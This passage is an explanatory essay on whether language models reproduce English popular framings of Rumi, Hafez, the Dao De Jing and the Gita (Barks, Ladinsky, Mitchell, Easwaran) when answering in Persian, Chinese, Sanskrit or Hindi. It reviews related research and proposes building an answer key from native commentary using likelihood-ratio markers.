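# Testing whether language models carry English popularizations into answers in Persian, Chinese, Sanskrit and Hindi

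## What does it mean for an English popularization to leak into an answer in another language?

For centuries, scholars have written commentaries on Rumi's *Masnavi*, the *Dao De Jing* and the *Bhagavad Gita* within each work's own language or tradition. These native commentaries usually belong to several schools that disagree. More recent popularizations, mostly in English, offer versions and accounts for general readers, and their writers often used neither the original nor its commentators. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, are trained on both kinds of writing. When somebody asks a model about one of these works in Persian, Chinese, Sanskrit or Hindi, the answer may follow the native commentaries or the English popularizations.

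Suppose a reader in Shiraz asks a chat assistant, in Persian, about a quatrain by Rumi, the thirteenth-century Muslim scholar and Sufi mystic. The quatrain begins *az kufr-o ze-islam*. The assistant replies in fluent Persian that the poet is inviting us to a place beyond right and wrong, where two people can meet without judging each other. The quatrain is real, but it doesn't mention right and wrong or two people meeting. Gamard's close translation, in *Apparently Irreligious Verses in the Works of Mawlana Rumi*, describes a desert plain beyond Islam and unbelief, and "for us" there is a yearning in the middle of it. The knower of God who reaches the plain prostrates, because the place has neither Islam nor unbelief nor any "where". The translation in Spirituality & Health's *The Ocean of Rumi* (2020) also has the plain, the yearning and the prostration.

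The idea of right and wrong in the invented answer comes from Coleman Barks, an American poet. In his English version, the speaker promises to meet us in a field "out beyond ideas of wrongdoing and rightdoing." The invented answer uses Barks's framing, though every word is Persian. A framing is what an answer takes a passage to be about, regardless of the words it uses to say so.

### Barks's Rumi

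Barks does not read Persian and has never hidden it. In 1976 the poet Robert Bly gave him a book of scholarly translations and told him that the poems needed releasing from their cages. Baha, a master's student at SOAS in London, quotes Barks's explanation that he was to rephrase them from stiff "translation-ese" into the free verse of Whitman and William Carlos Williams. Ajam Media Collective's *Rumi for the New-Age Soul* (2015) puts sales of Barks's books above 500,000 copies, in a market where a book of poetry rarely sells more than 10,000. Jawid Mojaddedi, a professor of religion at Rutgers who translates the *Masnavi*, writes in World Literature Today's *Following the Scent of Rumi’s Sufism in a Postreligious Age* that the line about the field is now the most frequently quoted verse in America.

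By Gamard's account, Barks kept that quatrain's idea of getting past concepts, but removed the Islamic content and added a moral contrast of his own that suggests going "beyond good and evil". The books contain many such changes. Another quatrain addresses Love, whom both humans and genies know better than they know Solomon's seal-ring. In Barks's version, people wonder whether Love is "spiritual or sexual", and the ring has become Solomon's wives. *The Difference Between Versions and Translations*, a long list on Gamard's website Dar al-Masnavi, includes a case where the houris, the virgins of Paradise, become the satisfaction of "all our sexual wanting". Genies and houris are part of Rumi's view of what exists, and in both places Barks replaced them with human psychology.

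In the doctoral dissertation *Rumi, the Poet of Universal Love*, Cihan-Artun (2016) compared the *Masnavi* passages in Barks's *The Essential Rumi* with a literal translation and found that Barks tended to omit references to the Qur'an, Muhammad, the Day of Judgment, heaven and hell. Rumi also sets Arabic verses from the Qur'an into his Persian without announcing them, and readers who know the Qur'an recognise them. Barks keeps some of these verses but tends to call their source "the text" or "the passage". In one place, Rumi tells the reader to recite the verse about God being engaged in some affair every day. Barks changes God to "the one" and the instruction to "Take that as your text." Cihan-Artun connects these changes with Barks's stated conviction that no scripture has an exclusive claim to revelation.

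In *A Hermeneutical Investigation of Coleman Barks' Reading of Metaphysical Themes in Masnavi-ye-Ma‘navi*, the Iranian critic Kiani (2025) objects to Barks's treatment of Rumi's metaphysics. Kiani discusses the couplets in which Rumi borrows the Qur'an's camel that cannot pass through the eye of a needle. In the Persian, only the shears of ascetic discipline and works can thin the camel. In Barks's version, the camel is an "ego-beast with baggage", thinned by "practices" and "doing things". More broadly, Kiani argues that Barks separates Rumi from his Islamic-philosophical foundations and aligns the verses with secular culture and New Age spirituality.

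One can push this criticism too far. Mojaddedi points out that Barks worked from the most literal academic translations he could get, so it is rarely hard to identify the Persian poem behind a version. Mojaddedi also thinks that Rumi did place mystical perception above ritual and dogma. A Religion Dispatches piece defending Barks mentions that he has a dedicated following in the Middle East and an honorary doctorate from the University of Tehran. The quatrain still doesn't mention right and wrong, but Barks's reading and the Persian reading overlap in places, so a test has to focus on where they differ.

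### Hafez, the Dao De Jing and the Gita

The American writer Daniel Ladinsky published *The Gift* in 1999 as poems by Hafez, the fourteenth-century poet of Shiraz. Ladinsky does not read Persian, and he has described a dream in which Hafez sang lines to him in English. Scholars of Persian know of no originals for these poems. In the best known of them, the sun never tells the earth that it owes the sun anything. An English-only quotation is a line like this one, credited to a classical author but with no known original in the author's language. If a Persian answer attributes such a line to Hafez, the line originated in English, whatever route it took afterwards.

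Stephen Mitchell's *Tao Te Ching* (1988) is closer to Barks. Mitchell acknowledges in his foreword that he worked from a literal version and many other translations, not from the Chinese, and he names long Zen training as his most important preparation. In chapter 46, he replaces the horses that go back to manuring the fields when the world follows the Way with factories making trucks and tractors. Few people will be misled by such an open modernisation, but his framing is harder to notice. Much of the *Dao De Jing* is advice to rulers, and early Chinese commentators read it as that and as advice on cultivating the body. Mitchell explains *wu wei*, acting without forcing, through the athlete whose stroke happens by itself. If a reader in Beijing asks about *wu wei* and gets an answer about peak performance, the answer may come from Mitchell's book or one of the many English books like it.

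The *Gita* is a messier case because its popular English reading also has Indian precedents. In the poem, Krishna persuades the warrior Arjuna, on a battlefield, to fight. A common popular reading in English treats the battle as a struggle inside the self. Eknath Easwaran's 1985 translation, which has sold very widely in the United States, titles the first chapter "The War Within". The great Sanskrit commentators Shankara and Ramanuja write about a warrior who has a duty to fight an actual war. But Easwaran knew Sanskrit, Gandhi had already made the inner battle famous in India, and Abhinavagupta, commenting in Kashmir around the year 1000, records an allegorical reading of the field and its armies. A Hindi answer that describes the war as an inner one is therefore weak evidence of leakage from English.

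### A definition that turns on what the model learned

Saying that an answer takes its framing "from English" is a claim about how the model was trained. Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The same parameters are used for every language in the collection, and English usually makes up by far the largest share of the text. Developers later train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which shapes their tone, length and caution, including caution about religion.

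The model uses the same parameters for every language, so what it learned from English pages can affect its answers in Persian, but it doesn't have to. Persian speakers call the poet Mowlana or Molavi, and Barks's lines about the field share hardly any vocabulary with the Persian quatrain, even in translation. The model will connect the American reading with the Persian poem only if training has somehow linked the two. Pages like Gamard's, which print Persian phrases, a close translation and Barks's lines together, may help create that link, although Gamard wrote his page to distinguish Barks's version from the original. A broad question, such as what Mowlana thought about religion, doesn't depend on any such match between particular lines.

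Leakage, then, is the appearance in a source-language answer of a framing that is there because of English popular text. The "because" is counterfactual:

A framing leaks if it would appear in the answers less often, or not at all, if the developers had left only English popular text about the work out of the model's training data.

Let *p* be the share of answers to a given Persian question that have the framing, and *p*₀ the share that would have it if the developers had left English popularizations out of the training data. Leakage is *p* − *p*₀. In an invented example, 40 of 100 answers have the "beyond right and wrong" framing and 10 would have it without the English popularizations, so leakage is 30 percentage points. If removing that text never adds the framing to an answer that lacked it, 30 of the 40 answers owe their framing to English popularizations, but nobody could tell which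 30. Because the definition applies to rates, a single answer can at most be a likely case of leakage.

The definition removes popular text but leaves English scholarship in place, so a Persian answer that follows an Oxford or Cambridge translator's careful notes is not leakage, even if the model learned it entirely from English. Leakage also doesn't have to make Rumi less Islamic. Cihan-Artun argues that popular writing in the West treated him as only incidentally Muslim for several decades, then began to present him as the ideal "good Muslim" after the attacks of September 11, 2001, largely based on the New Age reading. A Persian answer that presents Rumi as the model of a moderate Muslim for our times could therefore be leakage of this newer popular framing.

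For a commercial model, nobody outside the company can observe *p*₀. The developers do not publish the training text, so outsiders can't tell what English popular writing it included, and they can't retrain the model without that writing. The company could, but it is unlikely to pay for a second full training run to answer this question. If the assistant searches the web while answering, the framing may come from a page it has just retrieved, so a tester has to turn search off or treat those answers separately. No published study appears to have made the comparison for Rumi, the *Dao De Jing* or the *Gita*. An outside tester can estimate *p* by asking the question many times, but otherwise has to rely on indirect signs. Three signs would suggest leakage. The framing may appear more often when the same question is asked in English. The answer may contain an English-only quotation or another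 marker, a checkable feature that is common in English popularizations and rare in native commentary. The effect may also disappear for a control work, a comparable classic of the same tradition that few people know in English. Each sign has other possible explanations, so a case for leakage needs several of them together.

### What else could produce the same answer

Sometimes the commentators themselves hold the popularized reading. A Persian answer might say that for Rumi God is beyond both faith and unbelief. That sounds like Barks, but it is also roughly what the quatrain says, and Gamard quotes a line of the *Masnavi* that ranks the lover of God above both. The *wu wei* case has the same problem, since an answer about effortless skill may come from the *Zhuangzi*, another early Daoist classic, which tells of a cook who carves an ox without effort.

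Specialists disagree about how much of the popular Rumi is in Rumi's own work. In *Translating Rumi through the Prism of Ideology*, a study of English and French translations, Sedaghat criticizes two opposite distortions. The "liberalizing" one removes the Persian and Islamic character of the poems, and he finds it in the popular American versions and in Turkish translators as early as 1950. The "Islamizing" one presents the poems as pure Islamic doctrine, and he attributes it to Gamard and to William Chittick, whose anthology arranges the verses by religious content. Gamard, he says, either denies that the awkward verses are authentic or gives them a more traditional sense. The quatrain shows a little of this. Gamard's knower prostrates "(in prayer)", with the prayer in brackets because the Persian phrase just means that he lays down his head, so Barks's image of the soul lying down in the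 grass has some basis in the original. Sedaghat has commitments of his own. His "secular" and "antinomian" Rumi, who is wary of the Sufi orders and their hierarchy of masters and disciples, is hard to reconcile with Mojaddedi's, whose chief message is that you must find a qualified master and surrender your individuality to him. A tester who takes either scholar's view as *the* native reading will count the other's as contamination.

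A popular reading can also develop within the source language, without English influence. In World Literature Today, Mojaddedi describes movements in Iran that are inspired by the Persian Sufi poets and are "spiritual but not religious", a phrase Americans use to describe themselves. These movements appeal to Iranians partly because they have nothing to do with the seminary, which the ruling regime represents. An Iranian who writes online that Mowlana cared for the heart and not for the clerics could have reached that view without reading an American popularization.

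Some doubtful Rumi quotations also circulate in Persian. In one verse, Rumi keeps the marrow of the Qur'an and leaves the skin to the donkeys. Gamard considers it too radical to be authentic, but some contemporary Iranian editions of the *Masnavi* print it. The famous invitation to come, come again, whoever you are, is not in Rumi's collected lyrics, but it exists in Persian and has been attributed to Abu Sa'id, who lived two centuries before Rumi. A Persian answer that quotes either verse as Rumi's misattributes it, but the mistake could have come from Persian sources.

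Omissions are weak evidence of a leak, because a short answer leaves out nearly everything. Asked about the camel and the needle, a model may produce three sentences on humility and never mention the Qur'an. Barks leaves the Qur'an out too, but the model may have learned little Persian commentary, or its later training may have made it give brief answers or avoid religion. Much of what the critics hold against Barks is omission, so a thin answer can resemble his versions without being influenced by them. His additions, such as the right and wrong, Solomon's wives, and the ego with its baggage, are better evidence, because a lack of training on the commentary gives no particular reason to expect them.

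### The work's language and the answer's language

A source-language answer can be in the language of the work or in a modern language of its tradition, and how much the two differ varies a good deal across Persian, Chinese, Sanskrit and Hindi.

The leak is smallest in Persian. An educated Iranian today can read Rumi with some help, many people do, and Persian speakers quote him in everyday talk. A model can therefore quote the original and explain it in nearly the same language, and it has plenty of scholarly and popular Persian writing to learn from. Rumi lived in Anatolia, though, and some of the most important modern work on him, such as Gölpınarlı's, is in Turkish. Some traces of English are also harder to see in Persian. Sedaghat gives a couplet in which Rumi speaks of going to bed with an "idol", a word for a beautiful person; several English translators made the idol a capitalised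 "Beloved" or a "He", which could only mean God. Persian has no gendered pronouns or capital letters, so if a model has absorbed that decision from English, its Persian grammar won't show it, and a tester has to look at what the answer says about the idol.

Modern Chinese has a huge readership too, but the *Dao De Jing* and its old commentaries are in classical Chinese, which differs from the modern language in grammar and in the meanings of common words. Any explanation in modern Chinese is therefore something like a translation, and the model has to decide what a terse line is about before explaining it. The model can introduce a foreign framing at that step. Readings that the old commentators would not recognise can also come from a student's study guide or a Chinese self-help book.

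Sanskrit has an immense commentary literature but, unlike the other three languages, very little modern prose, and few people would put a question to a chat assistant in it. They ask about the *Gita* in Hindi, another modern Indian language, or English. A tester can still pose the questions in Sanskrit, but if the answers are poor, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is English influence or a shortage of modern Sanskrit to learn from. Testing in Hindi is closer to actual use, and Hindi has a large *Gita* literature of its own, including cheap annotated editions that have sold in the millions. But modern Indian history has shaped how Hindi readers understand the *Gita*, and English translations are part of that history. Gandhi, who later wrote about the book in Gujarati, first read it through as a student in London, in Edwin Arnold's English verse.

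## How could English framings reach such an answer, and do they?

No published study appears to have asked models about the *Masnavi*, the *Dao De Jing* or the *Gita* in Persian, Chinese, Sanskrit or Hindi and then checked whether the framing of the answers came from English popular writing. In related work, researchers have looked inside models for traces of English, asked them for the names of gods, given them moral surveys in two languages and counted which countries they pick as examples. None of this work examines how models interpret a text, but it helps in judging how a framing like Barks's could get from English pages into a Persian answer, and how likely that is.

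A leaked framing by definition starts in English popular text, so the amount of that text in the training data always matters. A model answering a question in Persian may draw on that text because its internal processing is close to English, because it writes out its reasoning in English first, because its later training was mostly in English, or because it searches the web and finds English pages. A later section covers another route, Persian pages translated from English.

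### More English text about the work

Few companies publish the share of each language in their models' training data. In The Jakarta Post, Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound, writes that English made up 89.7 percent of the training text for Meta's Llama 2, and that all languages other than English made up about 5 percent for Llama 3. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half the text on the web is English.

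These totals cover every subject, so they are a poor guide to how much text about Rumi a model sees in each language. To use invented numbers, a model's training data might hold 50 times as much English as Persian overall but only twice as much about the *Masnavi*, because Persian speakers write about it so often. Nobody seems to have published a real count for any of the three works.

Models learn repeated wording most reliably, and popular lines appear in almost the same words on a great many pages. Native commentary is longer and more varied, and the commentators disagree. Even if the two languages had equal amounts of text, a model might reproduce Barks's line about the field more readily than any one commentator's account of the quatrain.

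### Do models "think in English"?

A model passes every text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, a layer takes in a long list of numbers and passes on an altered list. These lists are the model's internal representations. The model uses the last list to score every token in its vocabulary, and a token with a high score usually comes next. If the list for a Persian word resembles the list for its English equivalent, what the model learned about the English word may affect what it writes in Persian.

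Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked for such resemblances in four open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. Their main tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to the lists from earlier layers to show roughly which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on calm water, English words for water, lake and sun appeared in the earlier layers before the French *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared at the end.

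Each model then generated 720 sentences, and the researchers checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared while the model was computing that word. In Mandarin, it had appeared for 41 percent of the words from Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71 percent of those from Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four. Llama 3.1 and Mixtral fell in between, at 55 and 69 percent. English equivalents appeared most often for nouns and verbs, and much less often for small grammatical words, at least in Aya and Llama.

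They also intervened in the models by computing a list of numbers from sentences about one topic (animals, say) and adding it to the internal representations while the model was writing, which pushes the model towards that topic. Lists computed from English sentences generally worked better than lists computed from the language the model was writing in. This is better evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the English-like representations affect the output.

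Schut and colleagues conclude that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. This is far from showing that English framings shape a model's reading of Rumi. The experiments used fairly ordinary words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and did not cover Persian, Hindi or Sanskrit. A sentence that passes through "water" before reaching *eau* doesn't pick up an American view of water. Similarly, a Persian answer could pass through "unbelief" before reaching *kufr* and still follow what the model learned from Persian commentary. The method also needs an English equivalent to look for, but *wu wei* and *dharma* each have several rival equivalents, and choosing among them requires interpretation.

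Barkin cites an Oxford study, evidently this one, for the claim that models do their core reasoning in English and translate at the end. The experiments are about which word or topic comes next in a sentence, and they leave open whether a model interprets a difficult passage "in English".

### Gods' names in ten mythologies

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, August 2026) is closer to classical material. It questions 18 open models about mythology, using 27 roles from a standard index of folk-tale motifs, such as the sun god or the supreme sky god, and a list of who fills each role in ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. It tests whether a model that gives the wrong name fails to distinguish the traditions at all, or distinguishes them internally but can't produce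 the right one.

The researchers compared three measurements. They first gave each model a sentence containing a god's name and role, without mentioning the culture, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the culture from the model's internal representations. At each model's best layer, the probe was right 79% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. They then had the models choose the right name from the ten figures who fill the same role in the ten traditions, and average accuracy was 67%. When the models had to produce the name themselves in answer to an English question, average accuracy fell to 26%. In all 18 models, the most common outcome was that the probe identified the culture correctly but the model gave a wrong name.

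The researchers infer that models represent the differences between traditions but lose them late, when turning representations into words. They also swapped internal representations between prompts about different cultures. Swaps in roughly the last quarter of the layers changed the model's preferred name most often. If the same happens with poems, a model might have learned the Persian commentators' account of a quatrain and still answer with Barks's.

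The drop from 0.79 to 0.26 is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The probe is given the name and only has to classify it, which the spelling alone allows it to do with a score of 0.60, while the open question requires the model to recall the name. Many people could pick Ukko from a list as the Finnish sky god but would never think of him unprompted. The multiple-choice version doesn't remove this difference, because it also supplies the name. Some entries in the answer key are also debatable. The key follows the index in listing Thor as the supreme Norse sky god, although the researchers concede in a footnote that the chief sky god is Odin.

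The wrong answers are better evidence about leakage. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its five answers agreed on their first word only 1.1 percent of the time. If a few famous names from English-language culture were crowding out the rest, a model that failed on a Finnish god should keep giving the same substitute, so this result counts against a single English default, at least for names. In multiple-choice questions, however, when models chose wrongly on Roman gods, they picked the Greek counterpart 49 percent of the time, against about 11 percent if the errors had been spread evenly. The researchers describe the general failure as a collapse onto dominant traditions, which fits these choices much better than the free answers. Rumi's quatrain may be more like the Roman case, since it has one very famous rival reading, but nobody has tested that.

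Chelombitko and colleagues also repeated the open questions in a living language associated with each tradition, such as Hindi for Indian myth. Scores were higher in English by 24 percentage points for Greek myth and 18 for Egyptian myth. They were higher in Mandarin by 7 points for Chinese myth and in Finnish by 6 for Finnish myth, while Hindi and English tied for Indian myth. The researchers attribute these differences to the language in which each mythology is mostly documented, which would support the idea that the balance of text matters. But they didn't measure that balance, and the Chinese and Finnish advantages are small. For Mesopotamian myth, which has no associated living language, both sets of questions were in English, and the scores still differed by 4 points. A language model also helped translate most of the native-language questions, and native speakers have yet to review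 them.

The language of the question affected which names a model could produce, as well as how many. Successes and failures on different wordings correlated at 0.57 within a language but only 0.29 between languages. Counting a name as recovered if the model gave it in either language raised the total by 8 points over the better language alone. So a model may produce something in Hindi that it doesn't produce in English, and a Persian question could bring out commentary that an English one doesn't. But the study didn't include Persian, and a god's name is much simpler to recover than an interpretation.

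### Written reasoning, later training and web search

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a reader asks about the quatrain in Persian and the model reasons in English, it has to put the poem into English before interpreting it. An English paraphrase containing "beyond" and "plain" is a better cue for Barks's lines than the Persian wording, which is a poor one. The Chinese company DeepSeek warned when it released its R1 model in January 2025 that R1 might reason in English even when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Persian and Hindi would be more exposed to this than Chinese. Nobody seems to have measured how reasoning in English affects interpretation, and Chelombitko and colleagues switched off written reasoning in the models that produce it by default. A tester could run the same Persian questions with written reasoning on and off.

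Later training, on example conversations and ratings, might also matter if most of the examples are in English. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, found a sign of such an effect. They asked open questions about culture, such as which traditional dances exist, and had the model choose a place to answer for. Models that had completed only the first stage of training spread their choices fairly evenly. Later versions of the same models usually named more countries but concentrated much more on the United States and Japan. For the OLMo models, whose developers release a version from each stage, most of the change came with the example conversations, and the training that followed did little to reverse it.

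The researchers made that comparison only in English, and the early versions needed a differently worded prompt because they continue text rather than answer questions. The comparison is still a reason to suspect that later training could affect an answer about Rumi. Developers may have included English conversations that quote the popular versions, or they may have trained the model to be so encouraging and inoffensive that it turns any religious poem into general comfort. The second effect isn't leakage, and it should also appear in answers about a control work.

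Web search is easier to check than the other routes, since a tester can often see which pages the assistant used. An assistant that turns a Persian question into an English search for Rumi will soon find Barks, but it is unclear how often assistants do that. If they find pages in both languages, there is some reason to expect them to lean towards the Persian ones. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) studies models that tend to follow documents in the language of the question. It compares culturally specific questions with general ones and finds little evidence that this happens only because local pages cover local topics better.

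### Evidence that a Western outlook persists

For "Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI", published in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*, Barkin put questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. He found that their answers reflected a Western way of thinking about people and relationships even when written in fluent Indonesian, which he calls "epistemological persistence". Answers about *pendidikan* (education) covered individual development, critical thinking and preparation for work, but largely left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian traditions emphasise.

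His other main example is *malu*, which dictionaries translate as shame or embarrassment. Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. When Barkin asked for a definition, the models mentioned this social side. When he instead used the word while describing a situation, all three treated *malu* as a private emotion. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

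Barkin's newspaper account has no counts, so it's hard to know how consistent the pattern was. He attributes it to the amount of English in the training data, but his experiments don't separate that from the effects of later training, or of Indonesian self-help writing that may treat *malu* the same way. His contrast between defining a word and using it is still valuable. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues report something similar in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. The models they tested often gave English-centred answers in other languages, and did significantly better at giving local answers when the prompt stated the cultural context. If classics work the same way, a model could correctly explain what Rumi's commentators say when asked, but fall back on the American Rumi when a user wants advice about a quarrel with her sister.

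Haslett and colleagues provide the best numbers on this side. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models two standard surveys of moral values, in Chinese and in English, and repeated each condition 20 times. One survey has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and purity. They used 19 questions from the other, about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They compared the pattern of each model's ratings with ratings from thousands of Chinese and American people.

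All 20 models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese. On a scale from −1 to 1, their similarity to the Americans was higher by about 0.18 on the first survey and 0.30 on the second. Giving the survey in the language of the people being compared raised similarity by only 0.017 and 0.042. Telling a model that it was Chinese or American had similarly small effects. Models from Chinese companies leaned toward the Americans by almost the same amount, even though the Chinese government requires models to embody socialist values.

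The researchers acknowledge that the cause is uncertain. They mention the amount of English text and the possibility that companies train new models on the answers of older American ones. A Chinese model could then pick up English framings even if its developers had gathered mainly Chinese text. But about a third of the gap on the first survey came from the items about care, which the models and the Americans rated much higher than the Chinese participants did. Companies train models to avoid harm, which could produce that part of the gap on its own. The first survey also separates the two nationalities poorly, since the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese participants' ratings.

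Other work has found similar results with different kinds of question. *Location Not Found*, a 2026 study, has 2,156 questions in 12 languages about things that vary from place to place, such as laws, dates and measurements. The questions don't name a country, so the language is the only hint. Across 32 models, answers leaned towards what is correct in the United States, even when the question wasn't in English. The scoring instructions also cover answers that explain local facts by contrast with America, which can be factually correct and still take their framing from elsewhere. The Argument, a magazine, asked chatbots in six languages whether a son's education should come before a daughter's, and they strongly disagreed with the idea in all six.

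Barkin treats DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as the main exceptions to the Western pattern, and notes that they tend to advise silence or indirect phrasing in a disagreement at work. Haslett's group, however, tested both companies' models and found them closer to Americans on values. Both could be right, since a model may give typically Chinese advice about manners but rate divorce as Americans do. The label "Western" is therefore too broad to predict how either company's models would explain chapter 46 of the *Dao De Jing*.

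### Evidence that the language of the question matters

The main results of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues are quite different. They put 1,320 questions to eight models in each of 24 languages. Each question, such as one about the values that shape family life in a place, left the choice of place to the model. Depending on the model, 43 to 78 percent of the places chosen were countries where the language of the question is official. By language, the figure was 57 percent for Persian, 48 percent for Chinese and 70 percent for Hindi, against 31 percent for English. Japan and the United States were the most common foreign choices, but they did not dominate everywhere. In Persian, the eight models together named the United States 544 times across 10,560 prompts.

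The researchers also found that the less web text a language has, the fewer countries the models named in it. In languages with little web text, the models mostly named the home country. At least when the task is to pick a place, then, a model short of Hindi text seems to fill the gap with India, which fits poorly with a simple account in which it would use American material.

However, the prompt told the model to choose a place and be brief, and the scoring recorded only which places it mentioned, not how it described them. A Hindi answer about family life in Jaipur could still give the kind of advice Barkin complains about, such as setting firm personal boundaries.

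*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) addresses content more directly, finding that the same request for advice gets culturally different answers in different languages. The researchers used an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, to decide which culture an answer reflected from its values, tone and moral reasoning. They also translated the answers to compare how a judge scored the same answer in different languages. The judge's list of cultures was short, with "African" and "Indian" as single entries, which is far too coarse to tell one school of *Gita* commentary from another.

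A change of language can also change a model's answers without bringing them closer to the views of that language's speakers. In an earlier study, now mostly of historical interest, Meltem Aksoy found that models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages than in Eastern ones. But Haslett and colleagues point out that other research had found unusually low purity ratings to be part of models' Western lean, so the lower ratings in Eastern languages did not bring the answers closer to those languages' speakers. They think the simpler explanation is that models performed worse in languages with less training text. So even if Persian and English answers about Rumi differ, the Persian ones may be no closer to Persian commentary.

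### What each side predicts for the three works

If models keep a Western outlook in every language, Barks's contrast of right and wrong should appear in Persian answers about the quatrain nearly as often as in English ones. Models from Chinese companies should describe *wu wei* as peak performance about as often as American models do, and asking in Chinese should make little difference. If the language of the question matters more, Persian answers should mostly follow Persian writers and keep the Qur'an and the Sufi vocabulary, and the American reading should be rare outside English.

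The country study suggests that English framings would influence answers most in Hindi. But the reading of the *Gita*'s battle as an inner one can't test this, because Gandhi and Easwaran share it.

Both predictions can also come true in one answer. A Persian reply might call the poet Mowlana, mention Konya and his teacher Shams, quote the quatrain correctly and then explain that we should meet without judging each other. Someone counting places and names would classify this reply as Iranian, even though its framing resembles Barks's.

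We can't tell from these studies how often that happens. A survey measures a model's values rather than how it interprets a text, and a model that rates care above everything else may still report accurately that Shankara wrote about a real war. Each mythology question has one correct name as its answer, whereas a passage of the *Masnavi* has several defensible readings. If the contrast that Barkin found with *malu* carries over to classical texts, a test that uses only direct questions about meaning will underestimate leakage. It would also need questions in which a user applies a verse to her own problem without asking what it means.

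## How are test questions and an answer key built from native commentary?

A tester needs an answer key to judge whether a Persian or Hindi answer follows an English popularization. For each test passage, the key lists the known readings, who gave them, and in what kind of text. Nobody appears to have published such a key, so the procedure here is a proposal. The counts in it are invented, but the readings come from real books.

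### Four bodies of text

An answer key with only two columns, English and native, would misclassify many answers. A Persian answer that agrees with Reynold Nicholson, the Cambridge scholar who edited and translated the *Masnavi*, would count as English, although his notes draw heavily on older commentators from the Islamic world. The key would also classify an Iranian blogger's remark that Mowlana cared only about love as native, even if the blogger had never read a commentary.

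A better key keeps four bodies of text apart:

- English popular text, such as the books of Barks, Mitchell and Easwaran and the many web pages that quote them.
- English scholarly text, such as Nicholson's notes and Mojaddedi's translation.
- Source-language scholarly text, which means the native commentaries and modern academic work in Persian, Chinese or Hindi.
- Source-language popular text, including sermons, study guides, self-help books and social media posts.

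A framing points to leakage only if it is common in English popular text and rare in the other three.

Some books on the *Gita* are hard to classify as either native commentary or English popularization. In *अनासक्तियोग और गीताबोध*, a Hindi edition of his *Gita* translation and chapter summaries, Gandhi (1932) admits that he knows little Sanskrit. He first read the poem in Arnold's English translation. Swami Chinmayananda, a modern teacher in Shankara's tradition, wrote his commentary in English for general readers. Gita Supersite, an online collection of translations and commentaries at IIT Kanpur, lists a Hindi translation of his commentary in its credits.

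The tester can sort such books by their language and intended readers, and separately note the writer's training and any language the text was translated from. Gandhi's book then counts as source-language popular text, and Chinmayananda's as English popular text. The Hindi translation of Chinmayananda also counts as source-language popular text, but the tester should flag it, because a model could learn an English popular framing from it without reading any English.

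### From passages to markers

The tester starts by choosing passages where the popular and native readings clearly differ. A few passages that popularizers ignore are also useful, since they show how well a model explains the work when there is no famous English reading of the passage. Each passage needs at least two questions, one about its meaning and one in which a user applies it to her own life. A native writer should compose the questions, since translated wording can affect the answers.

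The next step is to collect, say, 50 discussions of each passage from each body of text. They should come from different authors, because 50 web pages that copy Barks's lines count as one discussion. They should also be similar in length, because a forty-page commentary is more likely to mention any given idea than a short post.

People who read the relevant languages then list candidate markers. Each marker should be specific enough for two readers to agree on whether a text has it. "Mentions a place beyond right and wrong" is workable, but readers could disagree about whether a text "sounds New Age."

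To decide which candidates to keep, the tester works out a likelihood ratio for each:

likelihood ratio = the marker's rate in English popular text ÷ its rate in native commentary

If 40 of 50 English popular texts have a marker and 2 of 50 native commentaries have it, the rates are 80 and 4 percent, and the ratio is 20. If 30 of the native commentaries had it, the ratio would be about 1.3, and the marker would be useless.

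The ratio measures how far finding the marker should change the tester's mind. Suppose that before reading an answer, she puts the odds that it follows English popular text rather than native commentary at 1 to 4. Finding a marker with a ratio of 20 multiplies those odds by 20, making them 5 to 1, while a ratio of 1.3 moves them only to about 1 to 3. This assumes that a model following a body of text uses the marker about as often as the text does, and nobody has checked that.

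This comparison also covers only two possible sources. If 32 of 50 Persian popular texts have the same marker, its ratio against native commentary is still 20, but its ratio against Persian popular text is 1.25. Finding the marker in an answer would then be fairly good evidence that the model was not following a commentator, but almost no evidence that it was following Barks. The tester should therefore compare English popular text with each of the other bodies of text and use the lowest ratio.

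Small counts can also mislead. If none of the 50 native commentaries has a marker, the calculated ratio is infinite, but the true rate could easily be as high as 6 percent. If 40 of 50 English texts have the marker, the tester can therefore claim a ratio of only about 13. A tester who tries dozens of candidates will also find some that look good by chance. To guard against this, she can choose markers using half of the collected texts and calculate their ratios using the other half. Two markers that usually occur together, such as Barks's mention of right and wrong and his meeting in the field, should count as one.

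### The opening of the *Masnavi*

The *Masnavi* opens with a reed flute lamenting separation. The reed says that its cry has made men and women weep ever since it was cut from the reed-bed, and that anyone far from their origin longs to return. A tester might ask in Persian what the reed is complaining about.

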